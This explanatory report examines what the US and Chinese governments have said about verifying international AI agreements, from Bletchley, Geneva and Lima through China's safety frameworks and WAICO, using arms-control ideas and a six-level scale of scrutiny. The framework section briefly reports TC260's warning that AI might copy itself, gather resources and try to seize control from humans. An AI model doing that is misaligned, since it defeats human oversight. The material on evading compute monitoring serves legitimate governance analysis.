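# What the United States and China have said about verifying international AI agreements

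## What would it mean to verify an AI agreement?

In arms control, verification means determining whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2023 their officials have talked about testing AI systems, warning each other of accidents and, occasionally, accepting rules that would bind them both. Neither side will follow such rules on the strength of the other's word, the same problem that Cold War negotiators faced over missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would cap the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. According to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees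 of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI systems, through international coordination.

### Terms borrowed from arms control

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying. Monitoring is only the gathering, such as photographing a missile base by satellite. Verification also involves deciding whether the base holds more missiles than the treaty allows.

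That last decision is more political than technical, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report. The evidence nearly always leaves some doubt, so leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. The United States has therefore considered a treaty verifiable when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and has never required certainty.

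National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening systems, which it uses to monitor another country from outside, without needing anyone's permission. The United States and Russia would run theirs even without a treaty, since they also use them for ordinary intelligence. In on-site inspections, foreign or international inspectors visit the sites themselves. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that took effect in February 2011, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia in the first 11 months, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. Hosts can limit what inspectors see through "managed access", for example by covering equipment that the treaty does not concern.

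Those near-equal counts reflect what UNIDIR and VERTIC call a rule of reciprocity. Each party wants to see as much as possible of the others' activities, but can expect to see only as much as it lets them see of its own. Some American critics of New START doubted that the United States would learn enough about Russian forces, while others feared that Russia would learn too much about American ones. Reciprocity also applies when a party withdraws access. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next February, after which the United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

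### What there is to check

The verifier of an AI agreement could examine chips, the data centres that house them, training runs, finished models and the conduct of developers. Verification gets harder roughly in that order.

Inspectors can count chips, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Large data centres need so much power and cooling that they are visible from orbit. A training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, cannot be seen in this way, so a verifier needs records of which chips ran, for how long and on what. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility that inspectors could also check a developer's training data, using AI-text detectors to enforce a limit on machine-written material.

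Models are harder to verify. The UN board points out that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own systems, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything to an outsider. Verifiers are left with evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or behaviour but cover only what the testers thought to try. Evidence of a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the safety tests it promised and acted on the results, comes mostly from audits and from employees who can speak up safely.

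*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources. According to the report, they could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious work, much of it on monitoring hardware. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then. Much of the difficulty is that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose military and commercial secrets.

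### Six levels of scrutiny, and an invented treaty

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody on their territory may train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists published proposals with strict caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. To verify the agreement, each government would need a way to know whether the other was complying. That depends on how much scrutiny each accepts on its own soil, which may be much less than it demands abroad.

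| Level | What a government accepts | What the other side learns about the limit | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refusal of any check | Whatever its own satellites and spies pick up | What the data centres are computing |
| 1 | Silence, or a general principle | The same | The same |
| 2 | Notifying the other side of incidents | Accidents that the notifying government reports | Deliberate breaches, and anything outside the definition of an incident |
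| 3 | Exchanging testing methods | How the other side counts operations and tests models | Every actual count and result |
| 4 | Sharing test results or data about named systems | The size, place and date of declared runs | Undeclared runs and false entries |
| 5 | Inspectors or monitoring devices in each other's facilities | Whether declared sites match their declarations | Sites that nobody has declared or found |

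At Levels 0 and 1, satellites would help a good deal even without cooperation. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them at full speed would reach the limit in about four months. At a more realistic third of full speed, they would need most of a year. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. So, very roughly, a foreign satellite can find any site able to break the limit within a year, provided nobody is hiding it.

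A limit of 10²⁴ operations would be harder to verify, because a hundred chips in a shipping container could reach it in four months without cooling equipment that would reveal them.

Satellites cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An agreement that only states a principle does not solve this problem, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the standard warning. It has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, kept a weapons programme secret until defectors revealed it.

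**Level 2** includes the incident channel that came out of the 2026 US–China summits. In the hypothetical case, a Chinese official might call Washington to say that a company had miscounted and exceeded the limit. Such a call would be useful, but a government that meant to cheat would not make it.

**Level 3** is an exchange of methods for counting training computation. A limit means little without it, because two governments that count differently could each honestly accuse the other of cheating. For example, they might disagree on whether to count the further training that developers do on a finished model. Scher and colleagues think this training deserves its own cap, one-tenth of their main one.

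At level 4, one side declares a specific training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations on 20,000 chips at a stated site. The other side can calculate that the run would take about a month at full speed, or about three months at a third of full speed. If the site drew full power for a year, the declared run would account for only part of that time. The chips may have been serving users for the rest, so the mismatch is only a reason to ask about it.

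The UN board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Cryptography may narrow the gap between the two. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, Dong Ting argues that modern methods can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its data. It is much less settled whether hardware built for this purpose would satisfy two rival states. The UN board found that expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

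**Level 5.** Inspectors could count chips and rerun samples of the declared work. Sealed meters could record power use and the traffic between chips, but not the content of the computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Without continuous monitoring, a site with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit in five weeks and return to ordinary work before an annual inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspection as an invasive but established way to confirm where chips are; timing a chip's replies to trusted servers is newer and not invasive, but it only gives a location.

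Inspectors with full access to declared sites could still miss undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and that about a million would probably remain unaccounted for after further research. That is enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each, but it is an upper limit on what someone could hide and doesn't show that anyone has hidden chips. One remedy is the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which can begin within 12 hours of notice and which the accused state may not refuse. An AI treaty with that clause would be at the top of the scale.

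### Who speaks for each government

In Washington, the President can commit the executive branch, and executive orders and White House fact sheets carry his authority. Several departments share the work under him. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade talks from which the new AI dialogue grew, although his department has little history in AI. Commerce runs export controls through BIS and tests models through CAISI, which relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot block a release. The State Department has the arms control specialists. Individual members of Congress don't speak for the whole body, and their speeches bind nobody, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, after a debate in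 which verification was a central concern.

Xi Jinping has the final say in Beijing as General Secretary of the Communist Party. According to China Focus, his report to the Party Congress every five years is the most authoritative document in the Chinese system. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations and plans under the premier. Foreign Ministry diplomats state China's position abroad, but Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the bodies that manage AI at home. One of these bodies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), registers generative AI models and answers to a Party commission. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson's promise of joint testing is therefore stronger evidence of Beijing's diplomatic position than of any instruction to the CAC to prepare for it.

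### How much weight a statement can bear

The strongest evidence of what the two governments have agreed is a text both have signed, since each had to accept every word. The next strongest is a readout, one government's own summary of a meeting. A readout shows what that government wants people to believe, but it is poor evidence of what the other conceded. Two readouts that agree are much stronger evidence than either alone. After the May 2026 summit, however, Beijing listed an AI dialogue among the formal outcomes, while Washington at first published nothing to match.

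A prepared speech commits its speaker, and how much it commits the state depends on who is speaking. An interview carries less weight because the official may be improvising and colleagues may disagree, but it often gives the best account of the official's reasoning.

State-media commentary ranks last, though some of it carries more weight than the rest. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains that an editorial in the *People's Daily* represents the paper and therefore the Party's Central Committee. Articles there under the pen name "Zhong Sheng", a pun on "voice of China", rank well below editorials. The *Global Times*, which foreign journalists often quote, is a commercial tabloid and represents nobody in particular, but it can still show what pressures the leadership is allowing to build.

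Wording matters more in Chinese documents than a foreign reader might expect. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025) describes how leaders announce policy through fixed phrases that officials then repeat verbatim. A new phrase about testing that spread through Party documents would be a policy signal. According to Wang, counting how often a word appears in one speech is a poor way to find such a signal.

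The lack of inspections in the Biological Weapons Convention shows that its members did not agree on them, but not who objected. Evidence of who objected comes from outside the treaty. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it feared for proprietary information. Similarly, if a US–China text on AI omits testing, the two governments did not agree on testing, which puts them at level 1. Either government is at level 0 only if it has refused testing in a statement or by its actions.

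## What did the two governments agree on AI in 2023 and 2024, and could any of it be checked?

Everything the United States and China agreed on AI while Joe Biden was president is at level 1, meaning general principles with no provision for checking them. The two governments signed one international declaration and co-sponsored two UN resolutions. They also held two summits and one round of talks, and the two sides published separate accounts after each. None of these texts requires either government to report on its AI systems or allow inspections of them, and none creates a body to judge whether a government has kept its word. However, one text discusses testing, and another contains a promise specific enough to work out what verifying it would take.

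### Bletchley: testing as the developers' job

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States and 26 other countries signed its declaration, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia. All the signatories accepted the same text, so there are no rival versions to compare.

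*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* puts a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on those who develop frontier AI and lists safety testing and evaluations among the ways to meet it. It also encourages "all relevant actors" to be open about "their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities".

A verifier could do very little with this. The Bletchley Declaration puts the main responsibility on developers, so a government can't easily breach it. The openness covers plans for testing models, not the test results. It also has to be "context-appropriate", which in practice lets each developer decide how much to disclose. If a Chinese company had released a powerful model without testing it, American officials could have said that the company ignored the spirit of Bletchley, but they would have had no procedure for establishing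 the facts and nowhere to take the complaint.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group went further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a statement on governments and AI companies working together on testing, and lists ten countries, the European Union, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list includes the United States but not China, and doesn't show whether China declined or wasn't invited. The United States also joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which shares research on how to test advanced models. The network launched in November 2024 without China, as *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out. From the start, the United States did its practical work on testing with partners other than China.

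### Woodside and Geneva: an agreement to talk

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The two readouts differ on what the talks were for. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through the talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks among several areas of "dialogue and cooperation" and does not connect AI with risk or safety. It also records Xi's complaint that US export controls and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

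A *Los Angeles Times* report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), says that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious at Woodside about an emergency line for AI, a sort of red phone. Such a line would have been level 2, but neither readout mentions it.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that US officials said on a press call beforehand that there would be no "particular deliverables", only an exchange of views on technical risks. They ruled out "any form of technical collaboration" and added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". According to Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024), the two sides would also discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", and officials expected no joint statement. The Chinese agenda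 was looser. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to cover export controls.

The United States had ruled out technical collaboration before the meeting began, which also ruled out verification by joint testing. The two sides could still have described their testing methods to each other.

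The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led a U.S. delegation from the White House, State and Commerce. It says China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry, the Party's foreign affairs commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator (CAC).

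Afterwards each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in the Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that it didn't say what kind of misuse. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the version on the Chinese government's website, reports China's "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression" in AI. It also calls for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, in line with the Global AI Governance Initiative that China had announced in October 2023. Both accounts describe the meeting as "constructive", one of the few descriptions they share.

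Neither account mentions verification. The closest either comes is the American statement that the two sides exchanged "perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". Geneva stays at level 1 because officials can describe an approach to safety without explaining how anyone runs a test. A more optimistic reading could place it near level 3, the exchange of testing methods.

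Americans who were there remember the meeting as a disappointment. Four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegation treated worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) cites, blames a mismatch between the technical experts the United States sent and the diplomats China sent. MacCarthy and Schonander agree and think it pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

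That explanation is probably only partly right. The Chinese delegation included the regulators who would have to carry out any testing agreement, even if the diplomats did most of the talking, and the two Americans in charge held policy posts themselves. The simpler problem is that China wanted to discuss chip restrictions, which the United States had announced in advance it would not negotiate.

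Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the *Los Angeles Times* a broader reason. He said Chinese officials "naturally view" an American proposal to limit some capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less worried than the Americans about losing control of AI, because they were less convinced that anyone was close to building a general intelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was so unconcerned. He thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. If Remler is right, Chinese negotiators had a good reason to avoid discussing limits that would preserve the American lead.

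Nothing in these recollections suggests that either side raised verification. The two governments had not yet agreed on which risks to limit, so there was nothing to verify.

### Why no second round followed

Neither government's statement set a date for another meeting. Sullivan discussed AI safety with Xi in Beijing in late August 2024, according to Camp and Bachman, but the expert talks did not resume.

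Sullivan attributes the break to the change of president. He says he told Donald Trump's incoming team that they should "really pick up that dialogue", but that their view was "far more laissez-faire" and they didn't seem very interested. This explains 2025 well enough, but not why no second round took place in the nearly six months between Geneva and the US election, when Sullivan was still in charge. His remarks about Beijing help more with that gap. He believes that Xi and Wang sincerely authorised the talks but "saw this as a longer-term process that would play out over time", while the Americans had only until January.

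In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan 2026), Sullivan concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Neither government named those areas in its public statement.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments agreed more easily at the UN General Assembly, perhaps because less was at stake. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. Camp and Bachman count 123 co-sponsors, including China. The United States then backed a Chinese-led resolution, adopted in July, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. China's UN ambassador said he was "very appreciative" of the American role.

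The two resolutions show what each government wanted from AI diplomacy. The American resolution covers only non-military systems and encourages governments and companies to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, including by disclosing how they monitor those risks. The Chinese resolution is about training, infrastructure and access. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which can easily be read as a criticism of US chip controls, but Washington supported it.

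General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. A state that ignores the passage on disclosing risk monitoring breaks no obligation, and nobody is responsible for checking whether states follow it. Both resolutions are at level 1, and co-sponsoring them required little of either government. Still, each government co-sponsored a text that the other had drafted, which went further than anything they agreed on in Geneva.

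### Lima as a test case

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The two governments again issued separate accounts, but this time both contained the same promise about nuclear weapons. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and, less than four hours later, a spokesperson's fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

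| Subject | Washington | Beijing, first account | Beijing, fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | No mention of risks; only cooperation and "AI for good for all" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words | The same words |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |

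China's first account left out the military sentence, but its second included it in words close to the American version, so the omission was probably an editing decision. The similar wording also suggests that the two governments agreed on it in advance. When a reporter at Sullivan's briefing that day said the sides had obviously negotiated the language beforehand, Sullivan didn't deny it. He later wrote that the nuclear sentence took more than a year.

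In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the readout would state the point about human control "as an agreement", but the readout says that the leaders "affirmed the need" for it. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mutual declaration rather than a formal agreement, because neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's. In their view, each side already meant to keep humans in charge, so the two negotiated when and where to say it.

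The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still sort early-warning data, rank targets or recommend a response. Later accounts have overstated it, including one in the *Los Angeles Times* that says the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

The two governments returned to human control of military AI in November 2026, but their Lima promise makes a better test case because both published the wording. An outsider who wanted to confirm even this narrow promise might begin with published doctrine, which says who may order a launch. But doctrine is only another statement by the government being checked. The outsider would also have to follow an order from the sensors that detect an attack, through the leaders who decide, to the crews who launch, and confirm at each step that no software could produce a valid launch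 order by itself. That would mean reading the code, inspecting the connections between the computers, and learning how crews tell a genuine order from a false one. The outsider would have to check again after every update, because a change to the software could invalidate the finding.

Even then they would have confirmed only that a person has to approve the order. Suppose a general has six minutes to respond to a warning, and a screen shows a 97 percent probability that an attack is under way. He formally makes the decision, but no inspection of the equipment could show whether he controls that decision.

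Neither military would allow such inspections. Anyone who knows how a launch order is sent and authenticated also knows a good deal about how to forge, block or delay it, and a country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders worries about exactly those things. China has an additional reason to keep an enemy uncertain about how its forces would respond, because its arsenal is smaller. Managed access like that used under New START wouldn't work, because the host would want to cover the same equipment that the inspector needs to see.

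Satellites also cannot show how much of a launch decision is left to people. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The outside world learned about it only after the Cold War, and accounts still differ on how much of the decision it left to the officers on duty.

One could argue that the Lima agreement doesn't need verification. If each side would keep humans in charge for its own reasons, as MacCarthy and Schonander suppose, neither gains much by cheating. This is plausible, though a government that expected to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war might still want an automatic response, as Soviet planners did. If the argument is right, Lima is a poor guide to harder cases. A limit on training runs would continually hold both countries back, so each would have a reason to cheat and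 to suspect the other of cheating.

Sullivan presented the Lima agreement as only a beginning. "You need to start somewhere," he said at the briefing, and he declined to predict further steps. By 2026 he was arguing that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear arms because algorithms, unlike missiles, don't have signatures that a rival can detect and count.

### Two military texts that China did not sign

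The United States had also been gathering support for broader rules on military AI. Its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has the support of 55 countries, by Camp and Bachman's count. Under the declaration, militaries should test their AI systems rigorously throughout their use, keep them within international law and hold people accountable for them. States that endorse it say they will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out.

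That clause comes closer to a reporting duty than anything Washington and Beijing agreed together. But the declaration isn't legally binding, each state decides for itself what is appropriate, militaries test their own systems, and nobody is assigned to read and judge the reports. The clause belongs at level 1, perhaps at the upper edge.

China took part in the February 2023 summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, and later declined to join the American declaration. It gave no detailed reason in public, but said that major powers "should adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" to these technologies. Almost the same phrase appeared in the Lima accounts the next year. So the Lima sentence on military AI was at least partly China's existing language, and China conceded nothing new by agreeing to it.

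The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed, including the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. The Blueprint recommends further discussion of "verification, validation and accreditation", which are engineering terms for a military checking that a system meets its specification before putting it into service. They do not refer to one state checking another. The Blueprint has no inspections and no compliance body, so China's decision not to endorse it isn't a refusal of scrutiny.

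China's position on nuclear weapons is less clear. The Blueprint says that humans should keep control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. China did not endorse it, but two months later, at Lima, it accepted human control over that decision. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its mind, he told the press to ask Beijing. Russia may be part of the explanation, since Sullivan said it had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

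The wording may explain more. The Seoul text would cover an AI system that filters radar warnings, because such a system *informs* a nuclear decision, but the Lima sentence would not. China could have accepted the Lima sentence while objecting to the Seoul text. The United States had already made the wider commitment in 2022, in a joint document with Britain and France, so it has promised more about its own nuclear forces than it got China to promise at Lima.

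## What do China's AI governance initiatives say about testing and oversight?

China has written far more about testing in its own documents than in anything it agreed with Washington. From October 2023 to July 2026, its government, regulators and conference hosts issued a series of texts on how countries should govern AI. These texts repeatedly use the words "testing", "assessment", "monitored" and "traced", which a reader familiar with arms control could easily mistake for an offer of verification.

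A promise to build AI that "can be reviewed" could mean domestic regulation, a common technical standard, or an international check on a state. Under domestic regulation, a Chinese regulator might review a Chinese company's model. Under a common standard, engineers from several countries might agree on how to conduct a review, much as they agree on how to crash-test a car. Under an international check, American inspectors might review a model in Hangzhou. Only the last would be verification in the treaty sense, though an exchange of test methods would reach level 3 on the six-step scale. Asking who does the testing, on whose systems, and who sees the result can help show what the drafters meant.

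### The 2023 Initiative: one testing system or many?

Xi Jinping announced the first of these initiatives in October 2023, at a summit for the countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The Chinese phrase, 风险等级测试评估体系, could equally mean one system for the whole world or one in each country, because it has no article or plural. The English version sounds like a single worldwide system.

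The surrounding text suggests that each country would have its own testing system. Beijing recommends "tiered and category-based management" (分类分级), already a stock phrase among Chinese regulators, who had used it in their interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, to describe how Chinese agencies would supervise services in China. Beijing also wants "agile governance", meaning rules that officials can change quickly. That suits a national regulator, but a treaty verifier needs rules that stay the same long enough to check compliance.

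The Initiative says "R&D entities" should make AI easier to explain, keep it under human control and build technologies that "can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". It does not name a reviewer. "Monitored" translates 可监督, from *jiandu*, which means supervision by someone with authority, as when a Party committee supervises officials. Chinese has a different word, *jiance* (监测), for taking readings, which is closer to monitoring in arms control. The Initiative does not use *hecha* (核查), the word Chinese diplomats use for treaty verification.

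So in 2023 the developers were to make their systems reviewable, presumably for their own governments, and nobody abroad was to see the results.

Beijing closes by supporting UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI". Such an institution could in principle have inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. But Beijing also wants "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries" and "consensus-based decision-making", which would let a member block inspections of itself.

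Chinese officials soon sought to apply the Initiative at home. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, Gao Lin of the CAC, the internet regulator, proposed in November 2023 using the Initiative as the guiding framework for new standards. He was speaking to TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.

### Shanghai, 2024: sharing methods

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), from that year's World AI Conference, clarified that each country would have its own testing system. It encourages countries to set up risk-based testing "in light of their national conditions". Each government would therefore design its own tests, apply them to the systems it regulates and decide who sees the results.

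The paper adds a commitment to work with international bodies and specialist institutes on sharing "policies and practices of AI testing, assessment, certification and regulation". This is the clearest level 3 language in the series. A Chinese laboratory could, for example, explain to a standards committee how it tests whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent. The committee would learn the method but not how any Chinese model had scored.

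It is harder to say who made this commitment, because the Declaration uses "we agree" throughout but lists no signatories. It ends with a hope for "positive responses from governments". The Declaration is better evidence of what Beijing was happy for people to say at its conference than of a promise by any state.

### The safety frameworks: tracing, grading and an off switch

The most detailed texts come from the standards committee, TC260. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the risks of AI and matches them with countermeasures. It assigns the technical countermeasures to developers, service providers and users, under a mix of government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny, with no role for foreign governments.

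TC260 asks developers to "properly disclose" what their systems can do and how they might go wrong, but doesn't specify to whom. It recommends registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, which would extend China's existing model registration.

TC260's plan also calls for a better ability to "trace the end use of AI systems", to keep them out of the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American end-use checks have a similar goal but a different method: officials travel to another country to see whether a chip is where the buyer said it would be. Under TC260's plan, a company might notice that a customer keeps asking how to culture a pathogen, and cut that customer off.

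Loss of control comes last in TC260's list of risks, under ethics. The committee warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try "to seize control from humans". A few pages earlier, it also treats "technology barriers and export restrictions" by "certain countries" as a safety risk, clearly referring to the United States without naming it. Four months before TC260 published the list, American officials in Geneva had refused to discuss export controls as part of AI safety.

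TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it covers catastrophic risks much more than the first version did. An appendix calls for people to keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. The framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for emergencies. It also recommends an "AI safety assessment system" and grades risks by how intelligent the system is, what it is for and how widely people use it.

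This grading is very different from an arms control limit. Suppose one model answers the phones at a clinic and also helps run a power grid. The Chinese rubric would presumably give it a higher grade for the grid work than for the clinic work. Under the hypothetical treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations, the model would count once regardless of how it was used. A foreign verifier who knew every Chinese risk grade still wouldn't know whether China was keeping to the limit.

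The circuit breaker is closer to something a verifier could check. An inspector could ask an operator to trigger it and see whether every copy of the model stopped, including copies on rented servers elsewhere. But the drafters intend it for the operator's use, and Sheehan and Singer report nothing about showing outsiders that it works.

Some Chinese accounts emphasise the second version's international role. In its own statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC presents the framework as a help to cooperation "under multilateral mechanisms". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that it shows China is open to cooperation. Sheehan and Singer consider this possibility but conclude, on good evidence, that Beijing was leading by example abroad and not preparing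 any particular international agreement. The CAC launched the framework during China's cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and within ten days TC260 was recruiting organisations to write a formal standard on risk grading.

### The 2025 Action Plan and "mutual recognition"

Two months before that second version, the World AI Conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its safety passage repeats the call for risk testing and adds "the sharing of information" and emergency response on AI threats. If a government shared news of its own accidents, this would amount to level 2. But the plan doesn't specify who would share with whom, or whether a government would have to report a failure at one of its own companies.

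The Action Plan mentions "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". In trade, mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. For example, if a Chinese company wanted to sell a medical chatbot in Kenya, the Kenyan regulator would accept a certificate from the Chinese laboratory that tested it. Mutual recognition is nearly the opposite of verification, because Kenya would examine the chatbot less closely than it otherwise would.

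But regulators usually assess each other before accepting each other's certificates. Before the US Food and Drug Administration agreed to rely on European inspections of drug factories, it assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state. A similar arrangement for AI would let one government examine how another's testers work, and perhaps watch them run tests. That goes a little beyond level 3 and is the closest thing to an international check in any of these documents.

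The phrase appears in a list of ways for leading AI countries to support developing ones, between joint laboratories and training programmes. Nothing suggests that it was meant to cover the United States and China examining each other's laboratories.

The plan also calls for a "unified computing power standard system" in a paragraph on building data centres and networks. Engineers need common units to connect those, so the phrase may refer only to infrastructure, though it sounds like the common counting method that a cap on training runs would need.

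### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day it released the Action Plan, China proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The United States was not among them. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

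WAICO is independent of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026), although in 2023 China supported creating an AI institution through UN discussions. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement…* (2026). According to the summary, the body's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary mentions no power to test models, collect reports or carry out inspections. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications organisation of mostly post-Soviet states, gives more specific main functions, including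 harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

A post on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog about China's 2025 proposal sketched a WAICO that would monitor compliance, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Neither official account of WAICO includes that power. A standards body can still be useful, because inspectors eventually need agreed methods. But member states would need a further agreement to give WAICO inspectors, and that agreement would not bind the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies.

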